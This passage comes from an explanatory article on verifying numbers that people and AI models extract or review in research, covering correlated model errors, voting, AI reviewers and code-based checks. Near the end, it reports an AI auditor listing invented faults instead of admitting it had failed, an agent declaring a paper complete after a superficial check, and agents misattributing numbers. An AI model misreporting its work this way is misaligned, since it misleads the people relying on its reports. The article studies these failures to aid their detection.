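So a second extraction and a discussion removed only about a third of the faulty results. The high error rate alone could explain this. If the students' errors had been independent, both members of a pair would have got the same trial wrong in about 42% of the drug trials and 36% of the others, close to the shares still wrong after discussion. The match may be partly a coincidence, since some trials were surely harder than others and a pair could find the right answer in discussion after both had missed it. But when extractors are wrong this often, *c* is high even if their errors are independent.

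The students worked in their second language and received about $22 each, so professional reviewers would probably do better. According to the preprint of the same trial, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), students took a median of about 1.3 hours for each set of ten trials, and the comparison took another 27 minutes. Tang and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a third extraction.

Their experiment did not test verification, but two others did. *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, describes a pilot study with two pairs of reviewers and 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. In the first pair, both reviewers extracted the data and then settled their differences. In the second, one reviewer extracted the data and the other verified them. Zhu and colleagues give the error rates as 14.5% for re-extraction and 17.7% for verification.

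Extracting the numbers again took an average of 49 minutes longer than checking them, according to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017). With either method, the pooled results of the six meta-analyses did not differ significantly from those based on the reference standard.

These results are easy to misread. *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* recommends double extraction because relying on a single extractor can lead to 21% more errors. This figure probably comes from the melatonin study, in which a colleague verified the single extractor's work. The 21% is a relative difference, and the absolute difference was only 3.2 percentage points.

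Mathes and colleagues probably made an extraction error themselves. In their table, they give a significance value of 0.308 for omissions, but in their text they give it for inaccurate values. One of them extracted the data for the paper and another verified the extraction.

A larger experiment found almost no difference between the methods. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time*, had 26 pairs of people extract data from 48 studies, with a median of 121 items per study. Each pair used three methods:

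| Method | Error rate | Time per study |
|---|---|---|
| Re-extraction and adjudication | 17% | 142 minutes |
| Verification | 17% | about 90 minutes |
| Verification with software that links each value to its place in the paper | 18% | about 90 minutes |

Zhu and colleagues cite slightly different error rates, taken from the later publication of this trial: 15% for re-extraction and 16% for verification. The source links did not reduce errors either, although they leave a record that other researchers can follow.

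Many of the errors were probably misunderstandings or omissions that both extractors shared, since re-extraction should have done much better than this if the errors had been mostly random slips. In one set of reviews that Mathes and colleagues describe, about 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as taking a standard error for a standard deviation. Two people who don't know the difference will both enter the wrong number. Training the team on a sample of papers first, as Mathes and colleagues recommend, can prevent such errors, whereas a second untrained extractor is likely to repeat them.

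### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the other, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

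These percentages estimate *s*, and the example above uses the 60%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company had built them. Stronger models thus have a lower *p* but tend to have a higher *s*, which cancels some of the benefit. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two models.

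*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, while a table cell could contain almost any number. If one model drops a digit or invents a value, a second model is unlikely to produce the same wrong number. But a paper often contains only a handful of numbers that could plausibly be mistaken for the right one, such as the result for another group or an earlier date. For misattributed numbers, *s* may therefore be as high as in a multiple-choice test, or higher.

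*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found little overlap between the errors of ChatGPT and Elicit, which it tested on 30 articles in July 2024. Out of 90 extractions, ChatGPT got 14 wrong or incomplete and Elicit 10. Both failed on the same four, so *c* was 4/14, or 29%, compared with the 11% expected if their errors were independent. They made the same error in only one of those four, so *s* was 25%, though an estimate from four cases is very rough. Comparing the two tools would have exposed 13 of ChatGPT's 14 errors.

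### Two current models on eight papers

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* reports less favourable results for two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues had each model separately extract 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee surgery in young patients. A surgeon in training then graded all 384 pairs of answers against a reference standard that he and two medical students had produced.

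| Grades of the two models | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both fully correct | 315 |
| One fully correct, the other not | 24 |
| One partly correct, the other wrong | 2 |
| Both partly correct | 28 |
| Both wrong | 15 |

According to the paper, at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the detailed results in its table add up to only 339 (88.3%). This matters because an adjudicator who chooses between two answers can't choose a right one that neither model gave.

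The two models' grades differ in only 26 fields. In 43 others, both models were wrong or both were incomplete. A person who checked only the 26 fields with different grades and corrected them all would miss 43 of the 69 faulty fields, or 62%.

In practice, a team wouldn't have the grades before checking, so it would compare the answers themselves. If two wrong answers differed, the comparison would reveal the problem, but the paper doesn't state how many of the 15 pairs of wrong answers matched. It appears to count the 28 partly correct pairs as giving the same response, so checking only disagreements would probably miss at least those.

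Gemini fell short in 45 of the 56 fields where GPT-5.2 did, so *c* was about 80%. If the errors were independent, it would have been 15%. If only plainly wrong answers count, Gemini was wrong in 15 of the 25 fields that GPT-5.2 got wrong, which makes *c* 60%, compared with about 5% for independent errors. So the example above, with *c* at 0.5, was not especially pessimistic.

Many of the shared faults were minor. The researchers marked an answer as only partly correct if it gave a count without its percentage, or an average without its range when the paper reported one. Both models may have left out these details because the instruction didn't clearly ask for them, and a clearer instruction might fix this. The sample was also small and covered a single topic. Even so, anyone using this method has to look for missing details in fields where the models agree.

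Price is not an obstacle. The two models together cost $3.22 for all eight papers, and each finished in 36 minutes or less.

### Requiring more models to agree

A team can reduce undetected errors by accepting a value only when several models extract it, and sending the rest to people. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight small open models on the abstracts of 1,020 rheumatology trials. The models extracted the number of patients and classified each treatment as a drug or something else.

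At least four out of five models agreed on the number of patients for a median of 89.9% of the abstracts, and 99.2% of these numbers were right. They agreed on the type of treatment for 86.6%, and 97.8% of these answers were right. In a typical run, people would therefore have to extract about 100 of the 1,020 patient numbers, and about seven of the numbers accepted from the models would be wrong.

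Requiring more models to agree reduces errors but leaves more work for people. When at least two of the three models had to agree, the team could accept a classification for 99.8% of the abstracts, with 92.9% accuracy. When all three had to agree, accuracy rose to 98.2%, but people had to classify almost a quarter of the abstracts.

Courvoisier and colleagues also scored the original human answers, which two reviewers had produced separately and a third had adjudicated. These were right for 98.3% of the patient numbers and 96.3% of the treatments. The models' accepted answers scored higher, but the comparison favours them because the human figures include the hard abstracts on which the models disagreed.

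The reference standard could also contain undetected errors because, as with the psychology papers, the team rechecked only answers that differed from those of several models. Where at least four models gave the same answer and it differed from the humans' answer, another reviewer reread the abstract. This led to changes in 18 of 45 patient numbers. The reviewer could see the models' explanations, which may have influenced these decisions.

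An agreement rule can't catch an error that every model makes. One of the trials that Young and colleagues used combined non-invasive brain stimulation with electrodes implanted in the brain. All four models classified it as non-invasive, even though each quoted the sentence that mentioned the implants. The models agreed with each other on every trial in this column but missed the only invasive one.

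Researchers have also tried having models reconsider the answers they disagree on. In a 2024 experiment that Young and colleagues cite, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted 391 values from publications on prostate cancer trials. They agreed on 342 values, of which 94% were right, so about 20 errors went undetected. For the other 49, the researchers gave each model the other's answer and had it reconsider its own. The models then agreed on 25 more, but only 76% of those were right.

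Both models are now long out of date, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure still has a drawback. Before the exchange, each of the 49 disagreements was a sign that a person should check the source. Afterwards, the models agreed on a wrong value in about six of those cases, so that sign was gone. If models discuss their answers, the team should keep the original disagreements and have a person check them all.

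Voting can hide disagreements too. In the study by Li and colleagues, a model merged the extractions of three others by keeping any value that two of them shared. If all three differed, it kept the value with the highest stated confidence. The merging model did not have access to the papers, so it could not detect when the majority was wrong.

### Choosing the second extractor

The main weakness of re-extraction is that both extractors can make the same mistakes, so the second should differ from the first as much as possible. Running the same model again is the weakest option. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT extract the same data twice from 11 papers. The two answers received the same grade 98.2% of the time when the paper contained the information, but only 77.2% of the time when it didn't. A second run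 may therefore expose some invented values, but it will rarely reveal that the model has misread something in the paper.

A person and a model are probably a better pair than two models. In the rheumatology abstracts, individual reviewers were 23 percentage points less accurate when they had to add up the patients in each group, while the models were three to six points less accurate. People may notice things that all the models miss, as with the brain implants. Nobody seems to have measured *c* and *s* for a person and a current model on tables of results, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

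Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that an AI tool replace the second human extractor, who would instead reconcile differences between the tool's results and the first person's. Jensen and colleagues also consider ChatGPT good enough for this role. This saves one of the two human extractions but takes more work than having a person verify an AI's table. The first person also has to work without seeing the AI's numbers, or the comparison loses most of its value.

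The extra work is easiest to justify for the numbers that affect the conclusion. In the standards that Mathes and colleagues quote, Cochrane calls double extraction "particularly important" for outcome data but doesn't require it for study characteristics. For the remaining columns, two models can extract the values at little cost, and a person can resolve the differences.

In either case, someone should also check a random sample of the cells where the extractors agree, because no other part of the procedure can show how many errors they share. In the knee surgery papers, the two models received the same grade in 358 fields, of which 43 were faulty. A person who carefully checked 20 of those fields at random would have had a better than 90% chance of finding at least one fault.

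## Can another model do the checking?

A second model can take over part of the checking. The best reviewing models of 2026 find 80% to 90% of the numerical contradictions that researchers plant inside a paper. They find far fewer of the errors that can be detected only by checking another document, which include most errors in an extracted table. Some also flag so many correct numbers that a person has to repeat the whole check.

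### Four kinds of reviewer

| Reviewing model | What it sees | What it shares with the producing model | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | The table and the conversation that led to it | Training and earlier reasoning | The same |
| Same model, fresh session | Only what the team provides | Training | The same |
| Different model of similar strength | Only what the team provides | Probably much of the training text | Similar |
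| Stronger model | Only what the team provides | Much of the training text, and more if the developer is the same | Higher |

Suppose the agent in the image-filter example misread the log early on and took 86.2 to be Filter A's test accuracy. If it reviews its table in the same session, that mistake is still in the text it works from. A fresh session starts without it, but the same model may misread the log in the same way. A different model is more likely to read the log correctly, although models from different companies share many mistakes. A stronger model should misread logs less often, whoever built it.

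All four reviewers see the entered value, so they are verifying it, and it can influence them. Yang and colleagues found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be swayed by the answer it was judging and miss a wrong table reference. The team also has to provide the source, because reviewers can't detect a misattributed number like the 86.2 from the table alone.

### Is a different model better than a fresh session?

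*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ten ways of reviewing the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Each piece contained five planted errors (150 in total), of which one was a factual error, one was an internal contradiction and three were gaps, such as a missing function. Song ran every type of review three times on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions. The outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash.

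These are the average results for single reviews. The fresh session and the outside models received only the finished piece, without the original request.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |
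| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |

Song compared each type of review with the fresh session on a score that combines recall and precision. Only the second pass differed significantly, and it scored worse, so asking a model to look again in the same conversation is a poor use of a second review. The lightweight outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a model from a different developer is not enough by itself.

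The clearest differences appeared when Song combined two reviews:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair did significantly better than two reviews by Claude, but not significantly better than two by GPT-5.4. (The last row leaves out one piece because a session failed. On the same 145 errors, the mixed pair found 82.)

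In the run that Song used for the comparison, one review by GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, as many as two reviews by Claude combined. This seems to support using a different model, but GPT-5.4 was also the most capable of the three, and its strength could explain most of the result. Song tested only one model at each level. Separating the effect of strength from that of independence would require at least two more reviewers: a stronger model from the producing model's own family and an outside model of equal strength. Song proposes varying the producing model, the reviewing model and the context independently.

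Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent.

Before the analysis, Song audited the session records and excluded one of the three same-session runs. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been a model's unedited output. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to outside models, which the earlier scoring had counted as reviews that found nothing. With the excluded run included, the fresh session beat the same session by 4.1 points on the combined score. Without that run, the lead was only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that a fresh session alone improves a review.

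The same-model records also contain no raw output, and software matched findings to errors without anyone checking the matches by hand. In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English, but the software compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The reported precision may be too low for every reviewer, because a real error that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm.

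None of the material was a table of results, so the closest comparison is with the factual errors and contradictions. When GPT-5.4 also had the original request, it found 58% of the factual errors and 53% of the contradictions, compared with 48% and 37% for Claude in a fresh session.

### How many numerical errors do models find?

Until recently, models were poor at finding errors in papers. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one.

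Later that year, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from two calls to GPT-5. The first call looks for mistakes, and the second reviews each finding and removes false alarms. The checker found 60.0% of 90 planted errors, and 61.9% of those in tables and figures. People also examined 316 of the errors it reported in published papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

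Better models explain only part of this improvement. The authors and usually the journal's reviewers had missed the SPOT errors, while some of the planted errors were simple miscalculations. GPT-5 did worse on harder planted errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), it was the best model on papers from outside machine learning but identified fewer than half of the errors.

A newer SPOT score covers only errors in equations and proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found over 50% of these errors in mathematics and computer science papers, under a different grading method. This is not directly comparable with o3's 21.1%, because equations and proofs were already o3's best category, where it found 62.6% of the errors when given four attempts.

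The most useful recent figures come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the models' training data ended. About a quarter of the errors were numerical, such as swapped digits, a number in the abstract that differed from the main text in the second decimal place, or percentages that added up to more than 100. Each AI reviewer worked once from a one-sentence request for a referee report and once from 978 lines of instructions.

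| Share of numerical errors found | Short request, astrophysics | Short request, machine learning | Detailed instructions, astrophysics | Detailed instructions, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 55.6% | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 42.2% | 42.2% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 4.4% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

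Each percentage is based on about 45 errors, so differences of a few points mean little, but the larger gaps are clear. With the short request, three leading models from the same period ranged from 4.4% to 80.0%, so a team can't assume that every leading model is an adequate reviewer. Newer models will probably score higher, but a team still needs to test the one it plans to use.

### Does telling the model to verify help?

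Detailed instructions raised detection for almost every reviewer, especially the weaker ones. They also determined whether a model used its tools. Claude Opus 4.7 could run code in both conditions, but with the short request it only read the astrophysics papers and replied. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also help a model find errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. When they were also told to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and the claims about figures against the images, they found more, but still only 22.2%.

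Some of the planted errors were numbers in the abstract or introduction that contradicted the results. Without the instruction, Qwen found only 1% of these when it had just the text and 3% when it also had the figures. Pixtral found 36% and 20%. Both models are weak by present standards, so these rates are poor evidence of how current models would do. But the instruction nearly doubled detection, which fits the results from GPT-5.5's generation and the software experiment in which people found far more security flaws when told to look for them.

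Instructions don't have to be long. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a shorter version of theirs, the share of all planted errors it found rose from 61.3% to 68.9% in the astrophysics papers and fell from 81.1% to 76.1% in the machine learning papers. For a table of results, a reasonable instruction would tell the model to open the source for every cell and copy out the row heading, column heading and unit it finds there.

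The amount of material in a request probably matters more than its wording. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test with 450 faults planted in 150 papers. The model found 50% of the faults in single documents and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. It listed invented faults, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers, instead of reporting that it had failed to process them all. A team should submit one paper or a few rows at a time, and use code to confirm that every passage the model quotes exists in the source.

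### Checking a number against its source

A reviewer can find a contradiction within a paper without opening anything else. A wrong number in an extracted table is more like a paper misreporting another paper's findings, and Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors of this kind too. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 18.2% of them. Claude with tools could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it found 26.7%. The same team's system, Skepthical, has to retrieve and read each cited paper, and it found 46.7%.

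In machine learning, the models found 58% to 60% of the misreported citations without this forced retrieval, compared with 53.3% for Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had learned more of that literature in training. No model has been trained on a team's own experiment log, so the astrophysics results are the better guide to how well a model would check a results table. The reviewing software should always include the source in the model's input instead of making retrieval optional.

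bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, did this for a real dataset. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted 3,942 records of experiments on breaking down PET plastic from 561 papers. A second OpenAI model, the open gpt-oss-120b, then compared each record with the full paper. It accepted 67.5% of the records as written, proposed corrections for 30.5% and rejected 2.0% outright. Most of the corrections concerned the masses of catalyst and solvent. Papers often state these once in the methods section and then vary them as ratios in a table, so the extracting model had to calculate them.

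To test the reviewer, people checked 112 records from papers that had a hand-made reference, and agreed with the reviewer's verdict on 96 (85.7%). Both the reviewer and a simpler program had accepted 49 of these records, and all 49 were correct, which puts the error rate among such records below about 6%. But the simpler program needs the hand-made reference, so nobody can apply the same double test to the rest of the dataset.

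People also judged 120 of the proposed corrections. Of these, 59 fixed a real error, 57 replaced an entry with an equally valid one, and 4 were wrong. On this basis, bin Javaid and colleagues describe 97% of the proposals as real fixes or harmless, but only about half were needed, which matters to anyone who has to read them all. The team published the corrections as a separate list and did not apply them automatically.

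This kind of review is known to miss misattributed numbers and omissions. In one test, a model verifier accepted 19 of 47 misattributed numbers. The chemistry reviewer couldn't notice omissions because it examined only existing records. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that all the systems it tested had trouble with omissions, such as a deleted statement about which measurements the researchers had taken. It also cites an earlier test in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both versions of a document. One way to find omissions is to ask a model separately to list what the source contains, such as every run in a log, and then use code to compare that list with the table's rows.

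### False alarms

A reviewer that flags every cell catches every error but is useless, because its flags don't separate wrong cells from correct ones. Several leading models behaved almost like this in *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), which gave 14 models 105 sets of financial statements from 43 large American companies. Of these sets, 43 were unaltered and 62 contained one altered number. The prompt included a checklist of sums and relationships to verify. Nine of the models flagged 95% to 100% of the unaltered statements.

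Panda examined the 41 false alarms from one of these models, GPT-4.1, and found that its arithmetic was correct in 39 of them. The statements showed only some of the lines in the companies' accounts, so the lines didn't add up to the totals. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in lines that the statement left out. A results table can cause the same mistake if it lists three subgroups of patients above a total that includes a fourth. The instructions should state whether the rows are complete.

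Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms and found all 62 altered numbers, but some were easy to spot because they had decimals in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, the model found 79.0% of them. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 flagged every unaltered statement. Yet in the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues, a panel judged only 3.4% of GPT-5.5's findings on unaltered astrophysics papers to be clearly false. False alarms evidently depend on the task and the instructions as much as on the model, so a team should test its reviewer on a few tables it knows are correct.

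Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when errors are rare. In a synthetic dataset where 15% of the records contained errors, *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports that a model found 72% of the errors and flagged 2.5% of the correct records. If these two rates stayed the same, a check of 1,000 values would give these results:

| Values that are wrong | Real errors flagged | Correct values flagged | Precision |
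|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 108 | 21 | 84% |
| 2% | 14 | 25 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 25 | 13% |

As the producing model improves, a larger share of the reviewing model's findings are false alarms. Someone still has to examine every finding, but examining 39 flagged values takes much less time than checking all 1,000.

*SciReview* shows how much false alarms can change a ranking of models. GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall of three models on conceptual errors in research texts, at 62%. When a single false alarm was enough to fail a review, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

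The people who receive a model's comments have to spend time checking them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. They spent 469 hours on this, or roughly seven to ten minutes per criticism, including time to read the papers.

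A common fault was claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it. One AI review said that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction over several lines. Authors have to find the passage to answer such a comment. They also can't safely skip the comments that a model labels as minor. In Song's experiment, the outside models rated 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but they also gave those ratings to 55% of the findings that matched no planted error.

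### Why a panel of AI reviewers adds less than expected

Using several AI reviewers may not solve the problem of missed errors, because their comments overlap a great deal. Kim and colleagues compared every comment with every comment by another reviewer of the same paper. The two comments made the same criticism of the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs when both reviewers were AI models, compared with 3% when both were people.

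Review length explains part of the sevenfold difference. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five comments per paper, and the AI reviews averaged 4.2 comments, compared with 8.8 for the human reviews. In a longer review, each comment is paired with more unrelated comments, which lowers the percentage of pairs that match. If we adjust for length, an AI comment had roughly 0.9 matches in another model's review, and a human comment had 0.3 in another person's. The difference is still threefold, even though the AI reviewers came from three different companies.

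Overlap limits what another reviewer can add, although it is not always bad, since two reviewers who both find every error overlap completely. When Song added Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude and GPT-5.4, the share of errors found rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%. A person may add more, because in the study by Kim and colleagues, an AI comment and a human comment made the same criticism in only 5% of pairs. But those comments were mostly about methods and evidence, and no comparable figure exists for people and models who check the same table of numbers.

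## Which errors can be caught by code?

Code catches most arithmetic errors, and it can show that a number appears nowhere in a team's files. Misattributed numbers are much harder to catch. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested a program that searches an AI agent's files for the source of each number in the agent's paper. When the program confirmed a number, it was right 92% of the time, but it confirmed only about a quarter of the results. Someone still has to check the rest, most of which are also correct.

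A *consistency check* tests whether the numbers in a table agree with each other. A *presence check* searches the source files for a value. A *provenance check* tests whether the value belongs to the result that the table or text describes. Here is what each of them would do with the seven errors in the image-filter example, if the provenance check worked perfectly:

| Error | Consistency | Presence | Provenance |
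|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit (84.1 for 81.4) | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Misattributed number (86.2 for 83.9) | Caught, unless the agent used 86.2 to calculate the change | Missed | Caught |
| Omission (repeats for Filter B) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong unit (2.1 for 126) | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Wrong sign (+0.7 for −0.7) | Caught | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Wrong arithmetic (+3.5 for +2.5) | Caught | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
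| Invented value (9.7) | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The table applies to a log that gives times in minutes, lists no differences between runs, and doesn't happen to contain any of the other wrong values. The omission leaves no number to test, so none of the three checks catches it, but code can flag blank cells separately.

### Numbers that don't fit together

The simplest consistency checks recalculate totals, differences and percentages. They would have flagged the 95.1% in the knee surgery study, which doesn't follow from the paper's own table. In clinical papers, code can also check that the number of patients enrolled, minus those excluded at each step, equals the number analysed. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) includes this in a set of automatic checks for AI-assisted papers.

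Code can also check some statistics against each other. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and anyone can recalculate it from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size). For example, a two-sided t-test with t = 2.20 and 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.036, so a paper that prints 0.36 contains an error. A program called statcheck automates this check. A study cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran it on roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

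The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported mean of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7, is possible. Suppose 20 people answer and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The sum of the answers must be a whole number, but 3.47 × 20 is 69.4. A sum of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a sum of 70 gives 3.50, so 3.47 is impossible. The mean of *N* whole numbers is always a multiple of 1/*N*.

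The test gets weaker as the sample grows. When a mean is reported to two decimal places for 20 people, only 20 of the 100 two-digit endings can occur, so the test catches about 80% of randomly wrong means. It catches about 40% with 60 people and none with 100 or more. A failed test also doesn't show which number is wrong. The mean may be right and the sample size wrong, perhaps because someone skipped the question.

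*The GRIM Test*, by Brown and Heathers (2017), reports a trial of the test on 260 psychology articles. Only 71 contained numbers the test could check, but 36 of those had at least one apparently impossible mean and 16 had several.

The same reasoning works for accuracy scores. If the test set in the image-filter example had 500 images, the accuracy of a single run would have to be a multiple of 0.2%. One run could not score 83.9%, though the average of five runs could.

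None of these checks can catch wrong numbers that agree with each other. An agent that wrongly enters 86.2 and calculates a gain of 4.8 points from it passes. An agent that invents a whole table can easily make the totals add up. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a paper on detecting fabricated tables, points out that GRIM and statcheck were not designed for papers written entirely by a model.

### Numbers that occur somewhere in the files

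A presence check must allow for rounded and derived numbers to be usable. Nam and colleagues had a program compare 136 numbers in three AI-written demonstration papers with the results tables behind them. It found an exact match for 74 numbers (54%). Another 48 (35%) were rounded or derived from a value in the tables, and 14 (10%) could not be traced. A check that required exact matches would have flagged 62 numbers, including the 48 that did have a source.

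A more tolerant check lets wrong numbers pass more easily, and an agent's files may contain thousands of numbers that a wrong one could match. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured this, their presence check accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another. They also changed the last digits of real numbers to make values that were certainly wrong, and 88% of these still matched something in the files.

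Some agents check even less than this. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI research agents, reproduces the record of an agent finishing a 13-page paper. The agent counted the placeholders for numbers in its draft, reported that all 434 were filled, and declared the paper complete, although this check could not detect a wrong number.

### Where the wrong numbers come from

In *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. A language model judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity, but a failure does not necessarily mean that the agent made up its results.

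Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested that impression using the files the agents had left. They drew 18 of the submissions and labelled 256 numbers from them by hand, comparing the text around each number with the most likely sources in the files.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result described | 158 |
| Misattributed | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result (a setting, or a mistake in collecting the numbers) | 45 |

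Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 were real numbers in the wrong place. The team had deliberately included many numbers that its program had confirmed. After correcting for this, it estimates that about 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed. The six numbers that were not in the files weren't necessarily invented. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

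The misattributed numbers show several ways in which this can happen:

| What the agent reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline it was meant to beat |
| An average over three repeats | The result of a single repeat |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 | A line in a log saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |

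The labels are reasonably reliable. Two members of the team separately labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45, after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five changed, all towards misattribution, so the true share of misattributed numbers may be a little higher than the labelled share. All of the numbers come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, and the split could be different elsewhere.

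### Tracing a number to its result

The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built uses no AI model. It collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, along with the surrounding words or, for a number in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It then collects the numbers and their labels from the agent's logs and result files. It leaves out the agent's notes, code and drafts, because a number in a draft isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

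Each number from the paper then goes through three steps.

1. **Value match.** The program finds every entry in the files that rounds to the number in the paper. A percentage also matches the equivalent fraction, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

2. **Context score.** For each match, the program compares the words around the number in the paper (*C*) with the words in the entry's label and location (*E*). The score is

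   |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|),

   where |*C* ∩ *E*| is the number of words they share, |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of different words in the two together, and |*C*| is the number of words in the paper's context. The best match has to score at least 0.12.

3. **Decoy test.** The program repeats the search with ten false values, made by moving the last digit up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If any of these decoys scores as high as the real number, the match could be a coincidence, and the program doesn't certify the number.

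In one of the papers, an agent wrote that half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in its files round to this value. The better match, 0.87487, is labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scores 0.38. The decoys, which range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, all score lower, so the program certifies the number.

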